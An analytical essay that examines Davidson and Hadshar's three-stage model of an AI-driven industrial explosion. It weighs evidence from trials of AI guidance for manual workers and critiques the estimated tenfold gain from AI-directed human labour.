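# The three-stage model of an AI-driven industrial explosion: AI-directed human labour, robot factories and nanotechnology

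## What the three-stage model claims

The industrial explosion is a hypothetical period in which physical production grows very fast because machines can build more machines without human labour. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, present a three-stage model of how this could happen. The model starts from a world in which AI can already do the thinking that people now do at work. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI first to direct human workers, then to run factories in which robots build more robots, and eventually to control machines small enough to assemble goods with atomic precision.

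### Why smarter software is not enough

Most writing about runaway AI progress concerns the intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, March 2025) describes the feedback loop behind it, in which AI systems design and build more capable AI systems, so that AI capability rises faster and faster. In its classic form, this loop runs on software alone. An AI in a data centre might design a better turbine in an afternoon, but people or machines would still have to mine the ore, cast the blades and pour the foundations.

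Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that many people can picture servers becoming very smart but cannot picture what then changes outside the data centre. Part of the difficulty is that a clever AI would have few robots to control. By Shulman's figures, the robot industry made hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, while the car industry made more than 60 million cars and took in over two trillion dollars. He estimated that car makers could make about a billion human-sized robots a year if they switched to robots and produced the same mass of machinery. That switch would take time, since the precedent he cited, the conversion of American industry in the Second World War, took several years.

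*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, March 2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains why a world already full of machines does not grow explosively now. Machines have so far needed people to work alongside them, so adding more machines helps little when there are too few workers. A hundredth lathe, for example, adds little to a workshop with ten operators. If AI and dexterous robots could stand in for almost all skilled human labour, that shortage would disappear. Machines could then extract materials, make parts, assemble robots, and build factories and power plants. They could also make the chips used to train and run the AI that controls the robots. Their output would add to the capacity to produce more, so production would double many times.

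Davidson and Hadshar have in mind a set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Together, the factories can produce everything they consist of, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. The term "physical actuator" covers any machine that moves or shapes matter under control. Many early actuators may look human, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect later designs to drop the human form to be more efficient.

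### Doubling times and one-time gains

The claims about speed are given either as a doubling time, T, which is how long a quantity takes to double, or as a growth rate, g, which is the continuous yearly rate at which it grows. The two are related by T = ln 2 / g, or about 0.693 / g. The economist Robin Hanson, in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, puts the doubling time of today's economy at fifteen years, which is a growth rate of 0.693 / 15, or about 4.6 per cent a year. An economy that doubled every year would be growing fifteen times as fast.

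A one-time gain, by contrast, raises output to a higher level and then stops. If better management makes a factory ten times as productive, the factory makes ten times as much next year and the same amount the year after. Compounding growth continues because each increase helps to produce the next, as when new factories build more factories. Output that doubles every year passes ten times its starting level after about three years and four months, and a thousand times after ten years. A tenfold gain spread over "a few years" is therefore about as fast as annual doubling while it lasts, but output then levels off, whereas compounding output keeps growing.

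### The three stages

Davidson and Hadshar treat the first stage as a one-time gain and the other two as compounding growth.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Claimed speed | Why the stage ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People, while AI plans, instructs and coordinates | About ten times today's physical output within a few years, as a one-time gain | Humans can only work so efficiently |
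| Robot factories | Robots and other actuators that together make all their own parts and successors | A doubling about once a year at first, then faster as the technology improves | Machines of ordinary size cannot build things any faster |
| Nanotechnology, or atomically precise manufacturing | Very small machines that build a wide range of structures with atomic control | Doublings in days or weeks | Matter and energy on Earth run short |

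The three speeds are estimated in different ways. The tenfold gain is the product of rough guesses about the gains from better workers, better-run firms and a larger manual workforce. The annual doubling comes from comparing what factories and robots cost with what they can produce in a year. The figure of days or weeks relies on how fast fruit flies and rats breed.

The three figures also measure different things. The first is about total physical output. The second is about the number of robots and other actuators, and Davidson and Hadshar concede in a footnote that this number would not at first track the growth of industry as a whole, because people would far outnumber robots. If robots did one per cent of the world's physical work, doubling them would add only about one per cent to the total. The third is a guess at how quickly very small machines could reproduce at the limits of technology.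 A reader who joins the three into a single accelerating curve is assuming that robots have taken over most of the work by the second stage.

The fastest growth in the model would be brief unless each machine needed far less energy or industry moved off the planet. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that humanity uses less than a thousandth of the energy that the Earth's heat budget would permit. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings. If energy use rose in step with the number of machines, that increase would take ten years with annual doublings or ten weeks with weekly doublings.

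### Where the model came from

The core of the argument predates the three-stage model. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson observes that factories can double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, whereas the supply of human workers grows slowly. Since capital is of little use without workers, economies today have to grow mainly through innovation. Substitutes for almost all factory workers would remove this limit. Economists describe such an economy with an AK model, in which output is a fixed multiple, A, of the capital stock, K. If owners reinvest a share s of that output, and wear and tear is ignored, capital grows at the rate s × A indefinitely. Hanson thinks it plausible that such an economy would double every month or so.

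He gets a similar estimate from history. He puts the doubling time at a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and fifteen years for industrial society. Another such jump would cut it to a month or less. Three eras are a weak basis for a forecast, and the match between the two estimates is suggestive at best. His estimate of a month is also much shorter than the year that Davidson and Hadshar later settled on for the start of the robot stage.

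Shulman had already outlined the stages in a 2023 interview. In what he called a first phase, people wearing smartphones on headsets would work under AI direction, alongside the existing robot industry and converted car plants. In less than a year they would have built enough robots to out-produce human physical labour, and the robot population would then double within months. He pointed to bacteria and insects as proof that faster reproduction is possible. He was more guarded about artificial nanotechnology. He bet that engineers could go beyond biology in some important ways, but he noted that the chemistry is controversial and preferred to make the case without relying on nanotechnology. A follow-up interview the next year, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, suggested that a machine economy copying all its components every few months "could be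 a conservative estimate".

By March 2025 Forethought had published estimates of the speeds, but not the stages. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that industrial output could double every few years or even months, with doubling times possibly falling to days or weeks at the peak. Davidson and Hadshar's note followed on 21 May. A forum version in June opened with more precise headline figures, including a tenfold rise "within a few years"; the May text had given no timeframe for that rise. The body of the note is less consistent, giving the doubling time for robots as "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" in the last line of the appendix on initial speed.

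In Forethought's January 2026 podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill later call the robot factories "autonomous replicators" and nanotechnology "atomically precise manufacturing". "Autonomous replicators" is arguably a better label than "robot factories", since the key feature of the second stage is that the whole system can reproduce, whatever its parts look like. In Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, from July 2026, the physicist Damon Binder discusses a separate calculation of the robot stage. Using input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other, he finds that an economy with free labour could double roughly once a year.

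These estimates are not all independent. Shulman said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an earlier report by Davidson, on how fast AI progress might accelerate, grew out of Shulman's own work and that he had advised on it. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for pointing them to one of the two methods behind their one-year figure. A small group has been refining a shared argument, which is a good way to develop an idea but gives it less support than the number of publications might suggest.

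The authors call the document "a rough research note", shared for feedback, and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They describe the three stages as schematic and expect machines to replace human workers gradually, with no sharp boundary. They predict that an industrial explosion would go through all three stages if nobody intervenes, but they don't consider any stage inevitable, because people may choose not to expand industry beyond a certain point or not to automate physical labour fully.

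### Why industry would start later and grow more slowly

Davidson and Hadshar claim that the industrial explosion would begin later than the intelligence explosion and would at first run more slowly.

The industrial explosion would begin later because they expect AI to master cognitive work before physical work. Office work produces documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings from which an AI can learn how people do a task, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. The tasks of AI research, which matter most for an intelligence explosion, also cover a narrower range than those of mining, building and manufacturing. Finally, cognitive work takes place entirely on computers, so it avoids physical problems such as jammed parts and varying materials.

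Hanson reverses the order. He argues that if an intelligence explosion has to wait for machines at least as smart as humans, labour from factories will arrive first, since machines that smart could already replace factory workers. He is also sceptical of the intelligence explosion itself. People can imagine millions of feedback loops, but history contains perhaps five jumps to a much faster mode of growth, so describing a loop is weak evidence that it will cause the next jump. The disagreement about order depends on whether machines reach human-level ability for all kinds of work at once. Hanson assumes that a machine as intelligent as a human can do a factory worker's job. Davidson and Hadshar think that AI could do a researcher's job well before any robot could do a plumber's. If they are right, AI research can speed up while factories still depend on people.

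The weaker of the two arguments that industry would move more slowly compares current rates of improvement. AI chips double the computation they deliver per dollar about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Together, these gains double what a dollar of AI computing achieves roughly every eight months. For robots, Davidson and Hadshar suggest a doubling every one to four years. They base this range on Goldman Sachs, which forecast that robot costs would fall by 15 to 20 per cent a year and later estimated that they had recently fallen by 40 per cent in a year. This evidence is thin, and at the fast end of the range robots are improving more quickly than chips, so the gap depends entirely on algorithms.

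The argument from delay is harder to rebut. An AI model takes months to train, and its developer can then run millions of copies. Even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, building millions of them would take years, and a complex factory takes longer to build than a model takes to train. Shulman made a similar point about chips on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Better software immediately improves every processor its owner already has, while a better chip design takes months to reach production and does nothing for the chips already installed. He expected AI effort to go first where results depend least on replacing existing equipment, which means software first and heavy industry much later.

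Neither argument shows that industry would stay slow. The delays shrink as the technology improves, and a larger industrial base would supply more energy and chips, which would speed up AI. The arguments also apply mainly to robots. AI could begin directing human workers without waiting for any new kind of machine, because billions of workers already own a phone with a camera and a microphone.

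## How AI would direct human workers

For the first stage, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that workers could wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI could follow what each person is doing and give advice on the spot. AI would also use the recordings to improve how whole factories and industries run. On complicated projects, it would keep track of everyone involved and adjust the plan as work went on. Davidson and Hadshar describe all this in three bullet points and don't specify what the advice would consist of or how much it would help.

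### A novice and a gearbox

Suppose a novice wearing a camera and an earpiece has to assemble a gearbox, a metal housing in which shafts and toothed wheels turn on bearings. The AI has the drawings, parts list and order of assembly, and has to match them to what the camera shows. When the novice reaches for one of two bearings that look alike, the AI checks that it is the right one. When the novice is about to press in an oil seal backwards, the AI tells them to stop and turn it round. If the shaft then feels stiff, the AI might ask them to spin it near the microphone, suggest that a bearing has gone in crooked, and have them refit it before the cover goes on. An experienced fitter beside the novice would do much the same, but few firms can spare one for every beginner.

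The gearbox example is imagined, but Delphin, Soraruf and colleagues built a simple version of such a system for assembling a pneumatic piston, a cylinder in which air pressure drives a rod (*A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance*, 2026). Using a camera above the bench, the software recognises nine components and two screwdrivers, tracks the worker's hands and compares their path with a recording of an expert. It divides the assembly into eleven stages and accepts each one only if the part, its position, the tool and the hand movement all pass its checks. If a stage fails, the software shows why and lets the worker try again. At its most helpful setting, it also highlights the part to pick up, projects an outline of where the part goes, and loops a video of the expert doing the step.

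The software correctly identified the orientation of the piston's two end covers about 96 per cent of the time. For the rod, which can lie forwards, sideways or reversed, it was right only 28.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than the roughly one in three expected from random guessing. General-purpose recognition models could not reliably tell the front cover from the rear one, so the team trained its own on 942 photographs of these parts. A factory with thousands of products could not easily train a model this way for each one.

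An assistant that could follow any task would not need this preparation. Live video assistants of that kind exist, but they are poor at deciding when to speak. In *Omni-Life*, Hong, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve of them on 400 mostly computer-generated videos of everyday situations. In 290 videos the assistant had to give the right help at the right moments, and in the other 110 it had to stay silent. The best assistant handled 4.48 per cent of the 290 entirely correctly, while people managed 53.10 per cent. In a video of someone assembling a toy car, one assistant commented within the first second but gave no correction when the person fitted an arm wrongly more than twenty seconds later. None of the twelve handled any of the 97 videos that needed more than one intervention entirely correctly, and work on a gearbox might need dozens of interventions.

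Lack of knowledge does not explain all of this. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live correctly answered 78 per cent of multiple-choice questions about what to say, but made only 3.4 per cent of the required interventions unprompted. Reminding assistants of their task raised the share of interventions they made by as much as 17 percentage points, but added about 4.6 unwanted remarks for every minute in which they should have been silent, enough that most workers would soon switch them off.

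These failures suggest that AI could gain expert knowledge of gearboxes well before it could usefully help someone working on one. They do not refute the three-stage model, which assumes much more capable AI.

### From one bench to a whole project

As well as advising each worker on how to do their job, AI could use recordings from every bench to improve the job itself. If fifty people assemble gearboxes and most of them lose time aligning the same shaft, AI could design a jig that holds the shaft in place, or alter the housing so that the shaft fits only one way. If the assemblers run out of housings every afternoon, the problem is probably the machine shop's schedule, which advice to the assemblers can't fix. Production engineers already look for such problems, but they can watch only a few people at a time.

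The gains would vary widely by industry. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's forum post pointed out that metal and chemical plants typically run day and night already, so better-instructed operators would add little to their output. Factories that make finished goods have more spare hours, but they would have to redesign their products and change their equipment to make many more goods from roughly the same supply of material. The commenter saw more room for improvement in repair and maintenance. That seems right, because mechanics spend most of their time working out what is wrong, and AI could do much of that diagnosis.

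Coordination matters most where many trades depend on one another. On a building site, AI that tracked every crew could notice that a concrete floor will set late and send the electricians elsewhere before they arrive. This requires reliable information about who has finished what, but not a close view of workers' hands, so it might become effective before detailed advice on manual tasks does. Davidson and Hadshar expect a larger gain from better-run organisations than from better individual workers, but the trials below test only individuals following advice.

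### What happened when people followed AI instructions

The best evidence comes from a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use ordinary websites, and one could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They had no teacher or written protocol, and had to work out which materials to ask for.

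The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models made no detectable difference on this measure, though with nine successes in total the trial could have missed quite a large effect.

The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical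 task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success. The researchers added this pooled analysis after the fact because so few people had finished the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

How far these results apply to the first stage is debatable. The models date from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. More importantly, the models had no live view of the work, so participants had to notice that something was wrong, describe it or upload a photograph, and then decide whether to trust the reply. Novices often cannot tell that anything is wrong, which is when a camera would help most. But the models often gave wrong answers in the task that depended most on their technical analysis, and a camera would not have corrected those. Over the eight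 weeks, participants with AI also came to see it as less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

Systems that do watch people work have shown larger gains, but in much smaller tests. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) describes an AI system that guided people through physical tasks, including applying a tourniquet. People attempting a task for the first time succeeded 70 per cent of the time with AI guidance, 28.57 per cent with paper instructions and 20 per cent with no help. Those who had used the AI then succeeded 66.67 per cent of the time without it, so they had evidently learned something. The groups were probably tiny, since 28.57 per cent matches two successes out of seven. *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025) reports a test of a wearable assistant for assembly work, run by its developers. The nine participants'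 average time fell from 542.3 to 219.2 seconds when they used it.

Delphin and colleagues found much less. Eight employees of their institute, none with assembly experience, put together and took apart the piston over 70 trials, with full, partial or no guidance. Full guidance made their movements smoother, with fewer brief stops, but had no detectable effect on the time taken or the number of failed stages (11 with full guidance, 9 with partial and 9 with none). Practice had a clear effect on the time taken, which fell by an estimated average of about 22 per cent with each doubling in the number of trials.

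The comparison groups may explain part of this disagreement. Even without guidance, the piston workers had a screen that named the current stage and turned red when they had to repeat it. The people who tried unfamiliar tasks with no help had neither cue, and those two cues may be most of what a novice needs on an eleven-stage job.

On this evidence, AI guidance probably helps people who are new to a task and would otherwise not know what to do. None of the studies shows that it makes an experienced worker faster at a familiar job, and most manual workers are experienced. When Delphin and colleagues asked their eight participants what they would want for daily use, four chose no guidance and only one chose full guidance. In a comment on Davidson and Hadshar's forum post, one of the two concedes that it is "a bit unclear" whether instruction alone could bring workers up to the level of the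 best.

### The limits of verbal instruction

Some manual skill is hard to put into words. AI can tell a novice to tighten a bolt until it is snug, but the novice has to know what snug feels like. A wrench that measures force solves this problem, but no such tool exists for many other skills, such as sensing that a screw has started to cross its thread. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Video is better than text at showing how a hand moves. Guidance through glasses or a screen could include video, as the piston system did, but the worker would still need repetition to build up speed.

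*Lost in Instructions* (2026) studied a more extreme case, in which blind participants used AI-rewritten manuals to assemble, operate and repair household products. Their accuracy stayed below 50 per cent, and the AI's failures took up a substantial part of their time. Sighted workers would do better because they can check a part at a glance, but the result suggests that ordinary instructions rely heavily on the reader being able to see.

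Constant advice may also hinder learning. Delphin and colleagues cite a 1984 hypothesis that frequent feedback improves performance during practice but can weaken retention, because people stop working things out for themselves. Their study did not test what participants remembered later. Forgetting matters less if the AI is always present, but a worker who waits for each instruction will be slower than one who knows the job.

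AI would also have to learn from the workers it is meant to direct. Another commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post gave the example of a machine whose operator has to tighten a certain screw before every use. Manuals don't cover such quirks. An AI could learn them by watching, but for its first weeks in a plant it would know less about the machines than the people it was advising.

### Why this stage could start early

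This stage could begin before robots are available, because directing people requires only cognitive advances. AI would need sensors, a way to talk to workers, and enough computing power to process video. Much of this equipment is already on sale. *VisionClaw* (2026) tests AI agents that run continuously on smart glasses and act on what the wearer sees. The tasks included taking notes, writing e-mails and looking up products, which are very different from factory tasks such as fitting bearings. People using an agent with a continuous view took notes in 102 seconds on average, compared with 128 and 149 seconds for two simpler versions, but they succeeded only 58 per cent of the time, while people using the simpler versions always succeeded.

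The number of novices could also rise suddenly. Davidson and Hadshar expect many people to move into physical work once AI has made their cognitive labour worthless. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects a rush to build robots and automated factories, which would raise the price of physical goods and bring idle plants back into use. He thinks more people could plausibly work in factories while the boom lasted. The trials suggest that AI could help inexperienced workers, such as an accountant in their first week at a gearbox plant.

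### What could slow it down

Davidson and Hadshar say that the stage could in principle spread quite quickly, but that its actual pace would depend on human adaptability, regulation and other human factors. Consent is likely to be one of the harder issues. A camera and microphone worn all day would record private conversations, breaks and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Employers could also use the recordings to help decide whom to dismiss, or to train the robots that later replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge in a footnote that raising productivity might mean less freedom, and say they are claiming only that the higher productivity will be possible.

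Pay could become another source of resistance. "The Industrial Explosion" suggests that wages for physical work might rise, though this is less clear if many more people start doing it, and that they might become more equal, because AI direction would make workers easier to substitute for one another. A fitter with twenty years of experience could reasonably see that as a threat, since the experience would be worth less if a novice with an earpiece could do most of the job. The fitter would then have little reason to help train the AI.

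The European Union's AI Act already restricts some of this. It classes software that monitors workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their behaviour as high-risk, which places extra duties on its suppliers and users. It also bans most systems that infer employees' emotions. Rules like these would make it slower and more expensive to build a single system that advises, ranks and schedules everyone in a plant, but they would not prevent AI from telling a worker which way round a seal goes. Firms may also hold back because recordings of a production line contain trade secrets. Many would not want to send these to an outside AI provider, and running the AI on their own premises would cost more.

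Safety is a stronger reason for caution. A wrong or late instruction near a press or a live cable can seriously injure a worker. In *Omni-Life*, one assistant reported that a lift door had opened, but did so more than two seconds too late to be useful. The best assistant caught 31 per cent of the events in which timely help could have prevented a problem, and no other caught more than 9 per cent. But it also spoke in all 110 videos that required silence, and workers soon learn to ignore an alarm that never stops. Employers would probably use AI first for planning and for checking finished work, where a mistake wastes time and materials, and leave dangerous operations until much later.

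### Would machines do the job better?

Some readers doubt that this stage would happen. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post asked why a very capable AI would rely on the clunky method of instructing people when it could take over an old factory, adapt existing machines and train software in simulation to run them. The commenter argued that people need time to build muscle memory and would never build it if the AI kept changing the process. They also suggested that industrial robots may seem difficult only because humans are bad at designing them.

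Binder notes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, and that remote-controlled manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s. In those cases a person supplied the intelligence, and the machine could do skilled work. Even crude hardware can do a lot under good control. Amputees have farmed and welded with a prosthesis made of two rigid fingers on a cable. If AI could supply the control, many existing machines would immediately become more useful. Another commenter made the same point about drones and cars, where the hardware is already in place but the software needs to improve.

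Suitable machines are still scarce, and Binder writes that the machine tools needed to build more are scarce too. He expects robot production to go from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years. Even at that very fast pace, human workers would have to fill the gap in the meantime. Billions of people can already climb a ladder, reach behind a pipe and free a jammed part without any new equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* also treats it as an open question whether, even with human-level AI, we would know what machines to build in place of human labour.

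Adapting an old factory is also manual work, such as bolting motors onto lathes, running cables, fitting cameras and replacing whatever breaks in the first month. Until robots can do that, the quickest way for AI to get its machines may be to direct people to build and install them. One participant in the same discussion expected an AI at this point to get by with "hired human labor and clunky robots", which is probably closer to what would happen than relying only on instructed people or only on repurposed drones.

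A lack of muscle memory would still limit what those people could contribute. They would be most useful in installation, repair and construction, where the work varies too much for even skilled workers to master every task. For a movement repeated ten thousand times a day, an adapted machine would usually be better, as it often is now.

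## Where the tenfold gain comes from

Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI direction would make each manual worker about twice as productive, that better-run organisations would produce about three times as much, and that people leaving office jobs would roughly double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives a 12-fold gain, which they round down to about tenfold.

They offer evidence for the first two factors. By their reading, the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the mean, and top firms 1.7 to 3.7 times the mean. For the third, they say only that the switch to manual work "could easily be another 2X". Even if the workforce does double, the total gain could be anywhere from fivefold to fifteenfold.

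### How much more the best workers produce

The twofold figure is the ratio of an exceptional worker's output to an average worker's. Davidson and Hadshar set the exceptional worker's output at three standard deviations above the mean for people doing the same job. If output is normally distributed, only about one worker in 740 is that good.

In one of the two studies they cite, which covers mostly manual jobs, the standard deviation of output is about 20 per cent of the mean. A worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best in 740, therefore produces about 1.6 times the mean. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, found standard deviations of 19 per cent for simple jobs, 32 per cent for jobs of medium complexity and 48 per cent for jobs of high complexity. With those figures, the same worker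 produces about 1.6 times the mean in a simple job and nearly twice the mean in a medium one, such as a cook's. Twofold is therefore a reasonable estimate for skilled manual work and slightly high for the rest.

The other study, *It does not matter how hard you work* (Sheveleva, Jones and Harris, 2023), analysed 2.6 million records of 540 people moving delivered goods into storage at a British retailer's warehouse. After allowing for the product and the time of day, it found that lasting differences between workers had a standard deviation of 0.22 on a logarithmic scale. A difference of three standard deviations multiplies output by e^0.66, or about 1.9, which matches the higher of Davidson and Hadshar's two figures.

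But the product mattered far more than the worker. The average worker was 4.6 times as fast with an easy product (easier than 90 per cent of products) as with a hard one (harder than 90 per cent). A worker at the 90th percentile was only 1.9 times as fast as one at the 10th. AI can't exploit this by assigning only easy boxes, because someone still has to unpack the hard ones. It could get suppliers to pack them differently, but that improvement in organisation belongs to the second factor.

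In some jobs the spread is narrower still. Hoffman and Stanton (2024), in *People, Practices, and Productivity*, a survey of research on work inside firms, report that supermarket cashiers at the 90th percentile scanned about 21 per cent more than those at the 10th. Among service agents at a technology firm, the standard deviation was 13 per cent of the mean. Among bus drivers, the standard deviation ranged from 5 to 86 per cent of the mean, depending on whether researchers measured fuel economy, acceleration, braking or cornering. Hoffman and Stanton warn that such studies cover only jobs where employers can attribute output to individuals, and that these jobs may not be typical. In much repair and construction work employers can't do this, and the spread may well be wider.

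Davidson and Hadshar also cite the pay of American labourers, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. The top of that range is twice the bottom, but their factor compares the top with the average, and $26 is only a third more than the midpoint of $19.50. Pay is also a weak guide to productivity, since Hoffman and Stanton find that productivity varies much more than pay among people at the same level.

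### Normal curves and fat tails

David Manheim, a policy researcher, objected that assuming a normal distribution predetermined the answer. In a fat-tailed distribution, a few extreme cases account for a large share of the total, so the best workers could be many times better than the average. He conceded that most productivity measurements cover kinds of performance where fat tails can't occur. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied that the studies he had seen usually found normal distributions, even with objective measures of output, and found clearly skewed ones only in fairly elite knowledge work. He allowed that the true spread could be wider, because the measurements miss things like a worker's effect on team morale.

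Todd's reply linked to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), which puts the output of the top 1 per cent in many regular jobs at 3 to 4 per cent of the total. That figure looks wrong. If it were right, each of those people would produce three to four times the average, which would undermine Todd's case. The figure comes from a longer review by Daniel and Todd, *How much does performance differ between people*, which relies on Hunter and colleagues for ordinary jobs. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 19 to 32 per cent gives the top 1 per cent only 1.5 to 1.9 per cent of output, almost exactly half of what the review reports. Daniel and Todd warn that they were not especially diligent in double-checking their spreadsheets. The corrected figures support Todd's side of the argument.

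Some evidence also supports Manheim. In *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, Joo, Aguinis and Bradley compared how well seven distributions fit 229 samples of workers, including grocery checkers, wirers and electrical fixture assemblers as well as film directors and athletes. They judged a curve with an exponential tail the most likely description of 75 per cent of the samples. In a purely exponential distribution, the best worker in 740 would produce 6.6 times the average.

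That number shouldn't be used in the tenfold estimate. A purely exponential distribution would also make the worker at the 90th percentile 22 times as productive as the one at the 10th, but the actual ratio was 1.9 in the warehouse and about 1.2 at the checkout. Joo and colleagues also count a person's total output over a period, which in some samples is a whole career. People who work longer hours or stay in the job longer therefore have higher totals, and AI direction can't give everyone more years of service.

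Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017) argue in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law* that the evidence offered does not support the more extreme view that job performance follows a power law. Under a power law, a tiny minority can produce most of the output.

For manual work, it may not matter much whether output follows a normal curve or a log-normal one, which has a longer right-hand tail. A commenter on the forum version of *How much does performance differ between people* suspected that output in jobs such as cooking is log-normal and that researchers couldn't tell the difference. With a spread of 20 per cent, a worker three standard deviations above the average produces 1.6 times the average output on a normal curve and about 1.8 times on a log-normal one. The warehouse figure of 1.9 is already based on a log-normal curve.

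In their appendix on robots, Davidson and Hadshar cite a study that found a much wider spread in productivity. Measured in dollars, people one, two and three standard deviations up were 2, 7 and 25 times as productive as the median. A spread that wide would matter, but they don't use it for the tenfold estimate, and the spread in the warehouse and checkout figures is much narrower.

### Whether instruction can close the gap

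Even if the best workers produce twice the average, AI may not be able to teach others what makes them better. Sheveleva and colleagues interpret the lasting differences between warehouse workers as ability and motivation, but they had no data on how long each person had done the job. If much of the gap comes from experience, AI could supply some of the missing know-how. It could do less to improve workers' steadiness of hand, stamina or motivation. The trials of AI guidance found benefits mainly for novices.

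Motivation can make a large difference to productivity. In a well-known case from Hoffman and Stanton's survey, productivity rose by 44 per cent when the American firm Safelite began paying its windscreen fitters by the windscreen instead of by the hour. A large part of the gain came from better fitters joining and weaker ones leaving. A whole economy can't improve that way, because the weaker fitters still have to work somewhere.

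Hoffman and Stanton also report early evidence that many generative AI tools help weaker performers most. If the same held for manual work, the overall gain would be small. If the standard deviation of output between workers is 20 per cent of the average, bringing every below-average worker up to the average would raise total output by about 8 per cent. Bringing everyone up to at least the 90th percentile would raise it by about 27 per cent. The typical worker would have to outperform almost anyone now doing the job for total output to double.

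Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to take some workers beyond today's best, and they round their figures up partly for that reason. This is most plausible for jobs with many steps where one mistake ruins the product. 80,000 Hours calls this "o-ring production", after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If a machine takes fifty steps to assemble and a worker gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent of the machines will work. If AI checks raise the success rate to 99.5 per cent per step, 78 per cent will work, so useful output more than doubles even though nobody works faster. A team of beginners could gain this much, but an established factory could not, because far fewer of its machines would be failing to begin with.

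### What separates good firms from average ones

The threefold gain from better organisation is the largest of the three factors. Davidson and Hadshar base it on firms two standard deviations above the average, roughly the top 2 per cent. They stop at two because AI could improve planning quickly but would take much longer to improve a firm's equipment.

Even with that caution, the comparison still includes differences in equipment. According to IZA World of Labor's *The importance of measuring dispersion in firm-level outcomes*, output per worker often differs by about three to one between firms in the same industry, while output per unit of all measured inputs differs by about two to one. The second measure, total factor productivity, counts machinery and buildings as well as labour. Much of the threefold gap in output per worker may therefore come from better equipment, which an average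 firm would have to buy.

Binder treats the same gap much more cautiously. He uses statistics on American plants that the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau publish jointly, described in *Dispersion in Dispersion* (2021). He writes that in a typical manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50 per cent more per unit of input than the average. To estimate how much of this spread AI could plausibly remove, he draws on a 2019 study by Bloom and colleagues and counts four causes that AI might replace: management practices, research and development, spending on information technology, and workers' education. Together they account for about a third of the spread.

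Binder attributes the rest to pricing, location and measurement error. These statistics generally measure output by its value, so a firm that charges more for the same saw blade looks more productive even though it makes no more blades. A factory near a port also has an advantage that better management can't give every factory.

A third of 50 per cent is about 17 per cent, but Binder's formula uses logarithms and gives closer to 12 per cent for a typical manufacturing industry. He assumes 10 per cent elsewhere. He is calculating how fast an automated economy could grow, but the gap he measures is between present-day plants, so it applies equally to the first stage.

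Part of the disagreement with Davidson and Hadshar is about which plants to copy. If plant productivity follows a log-normal curve, Binder's figures imply that a plant two standard deviations above average is about 1.8 times as productive as the average plant, which is close to the bottom of Davidson and Hadshar's range. But if AI could remove only a third of that gap, the gain would still be only about 21 per cent. The gain depends mainly on how much of the gap comes from things that AI can change. Binder's estimate of a third is rough, since it is based on how strongly these factors correlate with productivity, and AI might find improvements that no existing plant has made. Still, he tries to separate out the part of the gap that better management could close, whereas the threefold figure is based on the assumption that it could close the whole gap.

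The first two factors may also count some of the same gains twice. Workers' education is on Binder's list of what makes a plant productive, so good firms are good partly because they have good workers. If AI has already raised everyone at an average firm to the standard of the best workers, that part of the firm's disadvantage is gone and can't be counted as a further gain. Training and supervision can be counted twice in the same way, since they are part of good management but raise the output of individuals. Hoffman and Stanton describe a worker's output as the product of three things: the firm's technology and management, the worker's ability, and the worker's effort. Multiplying separate gains in that formula makes sense only if each gain doesn't change the other terms, but comparisons between whole firms mix all three.

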